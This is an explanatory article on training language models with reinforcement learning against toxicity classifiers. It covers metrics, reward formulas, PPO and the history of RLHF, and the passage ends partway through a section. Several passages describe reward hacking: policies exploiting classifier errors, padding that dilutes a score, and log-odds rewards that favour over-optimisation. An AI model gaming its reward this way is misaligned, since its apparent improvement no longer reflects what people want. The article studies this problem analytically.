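# Reinforcement learning against toxicity classifiers as a precursor of preference training

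## What it means to train a language model against a toxicity classifier

Detoxification means changing a language model, or how people generate text with it, so that it produces less rude, insulting or hateful writing. Between 2019 and 2023, several research groups did this with a toxicity classifier, a separate program that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They converted the score into a reward, a number that training tries to raise, and adjusted the language model until its output scored well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's choices between outputs, uses nearly the same procedure with a different reward. The toxicity experiments are therefore a small and cheap way to study the general problem of what happens to a language model when training pushes it hard towards a score that only approximates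 what people want.

### How a language model comes to produce insults

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind most of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257. The probability of a whole text is a product, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, take as their starting point:

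p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The prompt is the text a user supplies, and the continuation is the text the model adds. If the prompt is "The film was", and the model gives "very" a probability of 0.1 and then "good" a probability of 0.3, the continuation "very good" has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The computer generates text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. The same prompt can therefore lead to many continuations, and a model whose continuations are mostly polite still gives some probability to an insult.

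Pretraining makes the documents in the training data more likely, and its objective doesn't mark the abusive ones as bad examples. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over GPT-2's web training text and found that it rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open replica of that corpus. OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums when collecting the text, but at least 40,000 documents in it had also been shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later quarantined.

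This is also why a model can continue a harmless prompt with abuse, because text on the web that opens the same way sometimes turns abusive. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". No word in it is offensive, but the next token "her" would lead toward a description of violence, while "his" probably would not. Gehman and colleagues looked at the prompts that led every model they tested to produce toxic text. Some were already toxic, and the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

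### What a toxicity classifier returns

The classifier in many of these experiments is Perspective API, a free Google web service with a model trained on online comments that people had labelled. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9.

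Perspective's toxicity score estimates the probability that a reader would call a comment toxic, rather than how harmful the comment is. Google calibrated the scores so that readers should find about nine in ten comments scoring 0.9 toxic. A crude insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat. Perspective has a separate score for severe toxicity. By convention, a text counts as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

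Perspective's scores appear less reliable on machine-written text than on human-written text. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgements and found 88% agreement and a correlation of 0.83 on 100 web documents, but 80% agreement and a correlation of 0.65 on 100 samples from GPT-2. Both sets are small, but the drop matters because during training the classifier scores only the model's own writing.

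Perspective also changes over time. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) notes that its scores reflect whichever version Google was hosting between January and May 2022. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active only until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the experiments with the original scorer.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

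To compare detoxification methods, researchers needed a common set of prompts. Gehman and colleagues built one from sentences in the open replica of GPT-2's training text. They scored the sentences with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 scale. They then cut every sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored each half separately. This produced about 100,000 prompts averaging 12 tokens, of which 21,744 are toxic by the 0.5 rule and 77,272 are not.

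Because of the sampling, this is a stress test and doesn't represent ordinary use. Half of the chosen sentences scored 0.5 or more in full, but only about 22% of the prompts did, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are harmless openings of sentences that a person finished in a toxic way.

For each prompt the tester draws 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scores them all. Two numbers summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. The following invented example uses three prompts and four continuations each:

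| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.62, 0.08, 0.20 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.12, 0.31, 0.09 | 0.31 | No |
| C | 0.07, 0.45, 0.15, 0.81 | 0.81 | Yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.58. Toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. Only two of the twelve continuations are toxic, and the average of all twelve scores is 0.25, so both metrics reflect a model's worst output rather than its typical output.

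On the non-toxic prompts, the smallest GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On the toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest GPT-2 on the non-toxic prompts, with a toxicity probability of 0.50. CTRL, a model that accepts a label for the kind of source to imitate, did only slightly better, at 0.44, when given the label for Wikipedia.

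GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, not the share of all continuations that are toxic. If all prompts were alike, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce a score of 0.48, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48. Prompts differ, so the true average rate is higher, but the calculation shows how strongly the metric depends on the number of continuations drawn. Figures based on 10 draws and 25 draws are therefore not comparable.

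### Detoxification without reinforcement learning

Later experiments measured reinforcement learning against four other methods. One of them trains the model further and the rest steer it while it writes.

*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) introduced domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which gives a pretrained model a second phase of pretraining on text from one field, such as biomedical papers. For detoxification, the second phase uses low-toxicity text. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, Perspective scored the whole open web corpus, and GPT-2 was trained further on the least toxic 2% of documents, about 150,000.

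*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes PPLM, a method that steers a language model's output toward a wanted attribute without changing the model's parameters. It attaches a very small classifier to the model's internal activations. Before each new token, the program computes which shift in the activations would make the attribute more likely, takes usually 3 to 10 small steps in that direction, and draws the token from the shifted model.

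GeDi (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), short for generative discriminator, steers a large model with a smaller one trained to write under two opposite labels, such as toxic and non-toxic. At every step, GeDi runs the small model under both labels and uses Bayes' rule to compute, for all candidate tokens at once, the probability that the text with that token added belongs to the wanted class. It then multiplies the large model's probability for each token by a power of that number. In the paper's tests, GeDi was more than 30 times as fast as PPLM.

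DExperts uses two extra models: an "expert", which Liu and colleagues trained on non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert", which they trained on toxic ones. Each token's new weight is

P(token) × (P⁺(token) / P⁻(token))^α

where P belongs to the original model, P⁺ to the expert and P⁻ to the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. With their setting of α = 2, a token that the anti-expert finds twice as likely as the expert does keeps a quarter of its original weight, before the program rescales everything to sum to 1.

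The published figures for these methods need care when compared across papers. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it. Drawing fewer continuations in itself lowers the expected maximum toxicity, which they reported as 0.32 on non-toxic prompts. Liu and colleagues drew 25 per prompt from a larger GPT-2, on a sample of 1,000 prompts, and got 0.520, only slightly below the unsteered model's 0.527.

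### The loop: prompt, sample, score, update

None of the four methods has the model write text, scores that text and then trains the model on the score. This is difficult because a classifier such as Perspective scores a finished text and, as Lu and colleagues point out, gives no token-by-token feedback. The model also draws each token by a discrete random choice. Ordinary training traces an error backwards through smooth calculations, so it cannot trace the score back through the drawn tokens to the model's parameters.

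Reinforcement learning needs only the number. It treats the language model as a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In the formulation of Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the reward arrives after the last word. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a prompt from a training set.
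2. Draw one or more continuations from the current policy.
3. Score each continuation with the classifier and convert the score into a reward, for instance 1 minus the toxicity.
4. Change the model's parameters so that continuations with high rewards become more likely.

Suppose one prompt yields two continuations with toxicity scores of 0.08 and 0.72. Their rewards are 0.92 and 0.28, and the average is 0.60. The update makes every token of the first continuation somewhat more likely in its context and every token of the second somewhat less likely. This is crude because it penalizes the harmless words around an insult as much as the insult itself. Over many thousands of samples, the harmless words also appear in good continuations, so the effects on them largely cancel, while the insult keeps losing probability.

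The experiments implement these steps differently. Lu and colleagues took 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used Perspective as the reward. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, had a chatbot talk to a frozen copy of itself and subtracted the classifier's toxicity probability from the bot's reward. Most versions also add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training.

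### What RLHF changes

RLHF adds two steps before this loop. In the first step of Ziegler and colleagues' procedure, the original model writes four continuations of a prompt, and a paid labeller picks the best.

The second step fits a reward model to those choices. The reward model is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that returns a single number r for a text. It implies a probability that the labeller picks continuation b out of the four:

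P(b) = e^r(b) / (e^r(0) + e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3))

If the four rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first continuation has a 61% chance of being the favourite and the second a 22% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

The third step is the loop above, in which the policy generates text, the reward model scores it, and an update with a KL penalty follows. Ziegler and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Optionally, they kept collecting comparisons on the policy's newer output and refitted the reward model during training.

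The same paper shows that the two kinds of training differ in little else. Ziegler and colleagues first ran their method with a sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, as the reward. They then replaced the classifier with a reward model trained on human comparisons and kept the rest of the method.

Toxicity classifiers and RLHF reward models both learn from human judgements, but the people judge different text and answer different questions. Labellers for a toxicity classifier read comments by strangers and answer one narrow question. RLHF labellers compare samples of the model's own writing and say which is better, so in principle anything they care about can affect the reward, including whether the text makes sense. In practice the distinction is less sharp. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text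 coherent, as one must with a toxicity classifier.

### Chronology, 2017–2023

The phrase "precursor of preference training" fits the toxicity experiments only loosely. They are the simpler case, but they did not come first.

Both lines of work drew on an idea that Jaques, Gu and colleagues used in *Sequence Tutor* (2017). They took a network that had learned to write melodies and trained it to follow rules of music theory, while a penalty kept it close to a fixed copy of the original. They did the same with a network that generates molecules. This method, called KL control, raises a reward while penalizing every departure from what the network learned from data. They used it because hand-written rewards are rarely trustworthy on their own. In the same year, Paul Christiano and others trained agents in simulated environments on human comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues took the first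 step of their method from that work.

In September 2019, the two lines of work were both applied to language within weeks of each other, and neither result depended on the other. Ziegler and colleagues released their work on human preferences, crediting Natasha Jaques for the KL constraint. Saleh and colleagues, including Jaques, released their chatbot paper, which was formally published in 2020. They believed they were the first to use reinforcement learning against toxicity in open-ended dialogue.

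After that, researchers also brought methods from preference training into training against classifiers. In 2022, Lu and colleagues published Quark, a method that sorts a model's samples by reward and trains the model on them with labels for their rank. They named PPO tuning in the style of Ziegler and colleagues as one of Quark's three sources. They also used PPO with a KL penalty as their main baseline, partly because OpenAI had by then used it with a learned reward to train a model with 175 billion parameters.

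In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) moved the scoring to pretraining by labelling the pretraining text itself. For toxicity, the "preferences" in the title are scores from Detoxify, an automatic classifier of toxic comments, not human comparisons of outputs.

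## Choosing a classifier and turning its score into a reward

Training against a toxicity classifier can use any program that returns a number for a text. The choice of program matters because training raises that program's score even where the score is wrong.

### What the classifiers learned from

Many of the classifiers in these experiments were trained on comments that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, gathered and paid people to rate. The largest public set comes from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and released about 1.8 million comments. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten raters saw each comment, and more than 100 saw some of them. Raters could choose very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, according to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, a classifier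 trained on this data.

The label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, so it is 0.8 if four of five did (*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, 2021). The same paper reports 8,899 raters and 1,804,874 comments, of which 120,084 (7%) have a label of 0.5 or more. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), the comment "Who would read a book by a woman" has a label of 0.83, while "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" has a label of 0.

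Fractional labels keep disagreements that a majority vote would erase, but they are coarse. With ten raters, labels come in steps of 0.1, so a single label can't distinguish a comment that 1 in 100 readers would find toxic from a comment that 1 in 1,000 would. A classifier can estimate such small probabilities only by pooling labels from many similar comments.

Perspective's model has changed since the detoxification experiments of 2019 and 2020. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single multilingual model that reads text character by character instead of in word pieces, which helps with misspelled and disguised insults. The model covers 18 languages and was trained on 38 million records, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service.

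Detoxify, an open library from the content-moderation company Unitary, contains three classifiers, one for each of the public competitions that Jigsaw held between 2018 and 2020. The "original" model was trained on Wikipedia comments, "unbiased" on Civil Comments, and "multilingual" on both. Hartmann and colleagues point out that moving from Perspective to Detoxify replaces the program but largely keeps Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Users should also record where they got Detoxify, because Unitary warns that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from the library.

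### What a score does and does not mean

Hartmann and colleagues dispute Google's claim that about nine in ten readers would find a comment toxic if it scored 0.9. They argue that the scores don't reflect how common toxicity is or how much raters agree, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

Suppose a score of 0.9 is exactly right on the balanced dataset, so that toxic comments with that score outnumber non-toxic ones by nine to one. In a collection like Civil Comments, where 7% of comments are toxic, the ratio at the same score would be 9 × 7/93, or about 0.68 to 1, so only about 40% of the comments scoring 0.9 would be toxic.

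The order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size. Unitary's main measure of quality, the AUC, is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one, so it depends only on order. For Detoxify's "original" model, the AUC averages 0.986 across the different kinds of toxicity, and squaring every score would not change it. But reinforcement learning averages rewards over samples, so the spacing between scores affects what the language model learns.

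A classifier can even rank texts in the wrong order of toxicity. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% for toxicity, and the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%. A policy trained against this classifier would learn to avoid the word "stupid" no matter what it describes. Classifiers also make systematic errors on some dialects and on words that name social groups.

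Unitary warns that its models may behave unexpectedly on text that differs from the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data. Output from a language model differs in several ways:

- **It is a fragment.** A continuation usually starts in the middle of a sentence and often stops at a token limit, while raters saw comments that someone had finished.
- **Its meaning may depend on the prompt.** If the classifier sees only the continuation, it can miss a threat that began in the prompt. If it sees both, the policy's reward partly reflects words that the policy did not write.
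- **It may be too long.** Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its documentation. Continuations of 20 tokens fit easily, but an insult late in a long answer would have no effect on the reward.
- **It changes during training.** As the policy moves towards high-scoring text, its output can become less and less like anything in the classifier's training data. Ziegler and colleagues could collect new human comparisons and refit their reward model, whereas an off-the-shelf classifier stays as it is.

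Gehman and colleagues found lower agreement on GPT-2 samples than on web documents. This result fits this list, although their GPT-2 had not been trained to optimise the score.

### A commercial service or a local model

Perspective was free and responded in about 100 milliseconds. Scoring 28,000 continuations one at a time would add about 47 minutes to a training run, or less if the run sent several at once.

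Perspective API's main weakness as a source of reward is that Google controls the model. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Google's Jigsaw unit retrained it without version numbers or a change log. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. An update during a training run would change the reward, and an update between two runs could make the later method look better than it is.

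Google stopped handling requests for access to Perspective API and for higher quotas in February, according to the API's shutdown notice, but existing users can still send it text until it closes at the end of December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on old text, but they can't use it as a reward, because training needs scores for text that the policy has just written.

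With a local classifier, the experimenter can keep a fixed copy, run it alongside the policy and read its internal outputs as well as its final probability. They can also retrain it or build their own. Faal and colleagues built a reward classifier that also learned to recognise mentions of social groups. However, a local classifier takes up memory, and the experimenter is responsible for checking that it works.

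Newer options include OpenAI's moderation service and guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The moderation service is free but, as Hartmann and colleagues note, again leaves experimenters dependent on one company, since the model behind its "latest" label can change. Guard models are language models that users can download and instruct with a written policy. The wording of that policy becomes part of the reward, so an experimenter has to record it as carefully as the model version.

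### Probability, log-odds or yes/no

The classifier's output still needs converting into a reward. Let p be the probability it gives to "non-toxic". The simplest reward is p itself, or equivalently 1 minus the toxicity score. A yes/no reward is 1 if the toxicity is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The log-odds are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

and they run from minus infinity to plus infinity. The rewards for four continuations look like this:

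| Non-toxic probability | Reward as probability | Reward as yes/no | Reward as log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −2.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 | 6.91 |

If the reward is the probability that a continuation is harmless, replacing a probably toxic continuation (0.10) with a probably harmless one (0.90) gains 0.80, almost 90 times as much as the 0.009 gained by going from 0.99 to 0.999. If the reward is the log-odds, the gains are 4.39 and 2.31, so the first change is worth less than twice as much as the second. Log-odds therefore keep rewarding further optimisation long after a human reader would stop noticing any difference.

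Log-odds are useful as a reward because most continuations are harmless to begin with. If every sample in a batch has a non-toxic probability between 0.98 and 1, rewards equal to that probability barely differ and provide little training signal. Log-odds spread these samples out. They also separate very toxic continuations from one another, which helps when the initial policy produces many of them.

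The disadvantage is that differences at the top of the scale are the least grounded in human judgement. Ten raters can't distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, so the difference between two such scores is likely to come partly from quirks of the classifier. A large reward for that difference encourages the model to exploit the classifier's errors.

The choice between probabilities and log-odds affects how strongly a KL penalty restrains the model, because the penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each nat of drift from the reference model. With a penalty of 0.02 per nat, a gain of 0.009 in probability offsets less than half a nat of drift, while a gain of 2.31 in log-odds offsets about 115 nats. Switching from probabilities to log-odds without changing the penalty coefficient therefore makes the penalty effectively much weaker.

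A yes/no reward removes the incentive to keep lowering a toxicity score that is already below the threshold, since every continuation there earns the same reward. It also matches the 0.5 cut-off in the toxicity probability metric. But it gives no credit for turning a severe insult into a mild one, treats scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites, and provides no signal when all samples fall on the same side of the threshold.

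When p is close to 1, its logarithm behaves like the probability itself. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises both p and ln p by about 0.009. The negative logarithm of the toxicity, −ln(1 − p), behaves like the log-odds and rises by 2.30 over the same interval. A paper that reports "the log of the score" as its reward therefore needs to specify whether the score is p or the toxicity.

### Rewarding the whole text or each sentence

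A single score for a finished text leaves the training algorithm to work out which part earned it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether scoring after every sentence would help. Their baseline gives the policy 1 minus the Perspective score at the last token. Their sentence-level version sends Perspective the text so far after each sentence and rewards the sentence with the drop in toxicity it causes:

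reward of sentence j = score(sentences 1 to j − 1) − score(sentences 1 to j)

Suppose the running scores after three sentences are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.60, and an empty text scores 0. The policy then receives a reward of −0.10 for the first sentence, −0.60 for the second, which contains the insult, and +0.10 for the third, because the score falls.

The three rewards add up to −0.60, the negative of the final score, because the intermediate scores cancel. The whole-text reward is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The two totals always differ by 1, so if training gives early and late rewards equal weight, both versions rank texts in the same order. Sentence-level scoring changes only the timing of the reward, which makes it easier to connect the penalty with the sentence that caused it.

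It also doesn't correct the classifier's errors. Sentence three may have received its 0.10 because it apologises, or only because its harmless words dilute the insult and lower Perspective's score. The whole-text version gives the same total reward, so it rewards such padding too.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large both ways, using PPO with a KL penalty and continuations of up to 48 tokens, and averaged the results of three runs. For each test prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, they sampled four continuations and took the highest toxicity score. They estimated fluency by perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2 XL, predicts the text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

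| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without detoxification | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The whole-text reward cut toxicity by about a third, and the sentence-level reward cut it by more than half. Sentence-level training also left perplexity almost unchanged, whereas the two steering methods more than doubled it. Phrase diversity hardly changed under any method. These toxicity figures are based on 4 draws per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues, who used 25.

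During training, toxicity fell much faster per step with the sentence-level reward, and perplexity stayed low. Wu and colleagues suggest that the denser reward helps locate the toxic content. It reduces the training steps and generated text needed, but not the classifier calls, because a three-sentence continuation needs three calls instead of one.

Perspective supplied the reward and, it seems, the test scores, a weakness this comparison shares with many detoxification papers. (The paper names a "Perplexity API", almost certainly a misprint.) The results are good evidence that sentence-level rewards optimise Perspective more efficiently, but weaker evidence that readers would find the text less offensive. The paper's human evaluation covers a different task, long-form question answering.

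### The Hugging Face example and its use in 2026

People who want to try this kind of training can start from Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a worked example in the documentation for TRL, the company's library for reinforcement learning on language models. Instead of Perspective, it uses a local RoBERTa model that separates hate speech from "neutral" text. Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity, so this reward may not penalize ordinary personal insults.

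The example takes prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, because harmless prompts rarely lead to toxic output and the policy learns little from them. It shortens each prompt to 10 to 15 tokens and has the policy write 30 more. Hugging Face tried three rewards: the probability of "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw "neutral" logit, the number the classifier computes before converting its outputs into probabilities. Training converged most smoothly with the raw logit, probably because scores cluster near the harmless end. Before training, GPT-2's continuations had a mean toxicity of only 0.016 by this classifier.

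A classifier with two labels computes two logits, and the log-odds are the difference between them, so the raw neutral logit only approximates the log-odds. If the neutral logit is 3 and the hate logit is −2, the log-odds are 5 and the neutral probability is 0.993. If the logits rise to 5 and 0, the probability stays the same, but a reward equal to the neutral logit goes up by 2. This may seldom matter, because the two logits usually move in opposite directions, but subtracting the hate logit from the neutral one would make the reward equal the log-odds.

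Hugging Face tested three models on 400 toxic prompts from a separate dataset of Wikipedia comments. The standard errors below follow from the published standard deviations, treating the samples before and after training as independent:

| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Drop | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
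| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The middle model clearly improved by this measure. The largest model's drop is smaller than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Hugging Face found that large models were hard to train and tended to collapse when the learning rate was too high.

Researchers still use the example as a testbed that takes little compute. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) used it to test a method that decides, at each update, which sampled continuations to learn from. The experiment trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on 28,087 prompts with the same reward classifier. It appears under the heading "Reinforcement learning from human feedback", although no human compares outputs in it. With the paper's best training signal, the versions that selected continuations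 at every update ended with about a tenth of the toxicity of standard PPO.

Hu and colleagues measured toxicity with a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward, so the policy could not improve its test result just by exploiting the reward classifier's errors. But the second classifier, which they took from earlier work, including the Hugging Face example, was an odd choice. According to its model card, Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, it detects offensive posts in Danish, whereas the prompts and continuations are in English. Hugging Face probably used the same model for its own before-and-after figures.

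A repeat test makes the 2026 result more credible. Hu and colleagues generated new continuations from the final models and scored them with the Danish classifier, the reward classifier and two English toxicity classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments, one of them Detoxify's "original" model. The roughly tenfold advantage over standard PPO appeared under all four.

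## Updating the model with policy gradients

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments on toxicity used a policy gradient. This method samples text from the policy, scores it with the reward, and changes the policy's parameters to make samples with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

### From a text's score to a gradient

Ordinary training cannot trace a toxicity score back through randomly drawn words, because the score doesn't change smoothly with the model's parameters. Suppose the policy draws the word "idiot", to which it gave a probability of 0.300. If a tiny parameter change lowers that probability to 0.299, the drawn word is almost certainly still "idiot", so the score stays the same. In rare cases the draw changes to another word and the score jumps. The slope of the score is therefore zero nearly everywhere, even if the experimenter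 has full access to the classifier.

The average reward over all possible continuations does change smoothly, because it depends on their probabilities:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Here y runs over the continuations of a prompt, π(y) is the probability the policy gives to y, and R(y) is its reward. The reward of a given text is a fixed number, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient (∇, the list of slopes for all parameters):

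∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and substituting this produces

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over texts drawn from the policy, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The program draws a text, scores it, computes the gradient of its log-probability and multiplies that by the reward. This algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

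Ordinary language-model training already computes the gradient of a text's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A REINFORCE update is therefore an ordinary training step on a text sampled from the policy, with the gradient multiplied by the reward.

### One update by hand

Suppose a prompt has only two continuations, a polite one with probability 0.6 and reward 0.9, and a rude one with probability 0.4 and reward 0.1. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If this average is the baseline, each continuation's advantage is its reward minus 0.58, which is +0.32 for the polite one and −0.48 for the rude one.

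The policy stores its preferences as logits, numbers that it exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. The slope of the average reward with respect to a logit is the continuation's probability times its advantage:

- polite: 0.6 × 0.32 = +0.192
- rude: 0.4 × (−0.48) = −0.192

A step of size 1 adds these numbers to the logits. The gap between the logits grows from ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to 0.789, so the polite continuation's probability rises to 1 / (1 + e^−0.789), or about 0.69. The average reward rises from 0.58 to 0.65.

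In real training the program sees only the samples it happens to draw, and here the baseline makes a large difference. The table shows how much a single draw would change the polite logit:

| Continuation drawn | Without a baseline | With a baseline of 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Polite (60% of draws) | +0.36 | +0.13 |
| Rude (40% of draws) | −0.06 | +0.29 |
| Average | +0.19 | +0.19 |

Without a baseline, sampling the rude continuation makes it more likely, because even its low reward is positive. The updates are still correct on average, but a single update can go in the wrong direction. With the baseline, sampling either continuation moves the model in the right direction, and the standard deviation of the update falls from 0.21 to 0.08.

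The averages are equal because subtracting a baseline b changes the gradient by b × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y). That sum is zero because it is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled text.

The true average reward for a prompt is unknown, so the baseline has to be an estimate. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple options. A running average of all earlier rewards takes almost no computation, but it ignores the prompt, so every continuation of a very toxic prompt tends to score below it. The leave-one-out method draws several continuations of the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others.

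PPO usually uses a value network, an extra model that predicts the final reward from the text so far. It can give each token its own advantage, but the experimenter has to train it alongside the policy, and its mistakes can bias the updates.

### PPO's clipping

Generating and scoring text is slow, so experimenters want to make several updates from each batch of samples. But after the first update, the samples come from an outdated policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated plain policy-gradient steps on the same samples often lead to destructively large changes to the policy.

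PPO compares the new policy with the one that produced the batch. For each token, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. There are four ways a token can leave it:

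| Advantage | Ratio r | r × A | Clipped version | Value PPO uses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.32 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.384 | 0.384 | No further push |
| +0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.256 | 0.16 | Pushes the probability back up |
| −0.48 | 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.384 | −0.384 | No further push |
| −0.48 | 1.5 | −0.72 | −0.576 | −0.72 | Pushes the probability back down |

Once a good token has become 50% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the PPO objective. But if an update accidentally made a good token less likely, PPO still corrects the mistake. The formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms because clipping alone would leave such mistakes in place.

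*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to TRPO, an older method that also limits each update but requires more computation. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39.

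Clipping limits the change within each batch, but changes over many batches can still add up to a large drift from the original language model. If a token's probability rises by 20% on each of ten successive batches, it ends up about six times as high. The toxicity experiments therefore usually combined PPO with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

### Peng and colleagues: punishing unacceptable sentences

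An early experiment used a related but odd update. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) wanted GPT-2 to describe norm-breaking behaviour, such as violence and rudeness, less often. Their classifier came from earlier work on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic that contrasts a boy who always behaves badly with one who always behaves well.

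They took the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and first fine-tuned it on a collection of stories. Then they gave it sentences from the collection, had it write the next sentence, and used the classifier's label C, which is 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. With L as the average loss per word, their formula for the sentence's loss simplifies to

loss = L × (1 + ρ × b × (1 − C))

where ρ sets the strength of the punishment and b shrinks by 0.05 with each round of training. An acceptable sentence keeps its ordinary loss, and an unacceptable one gets a larger loss.

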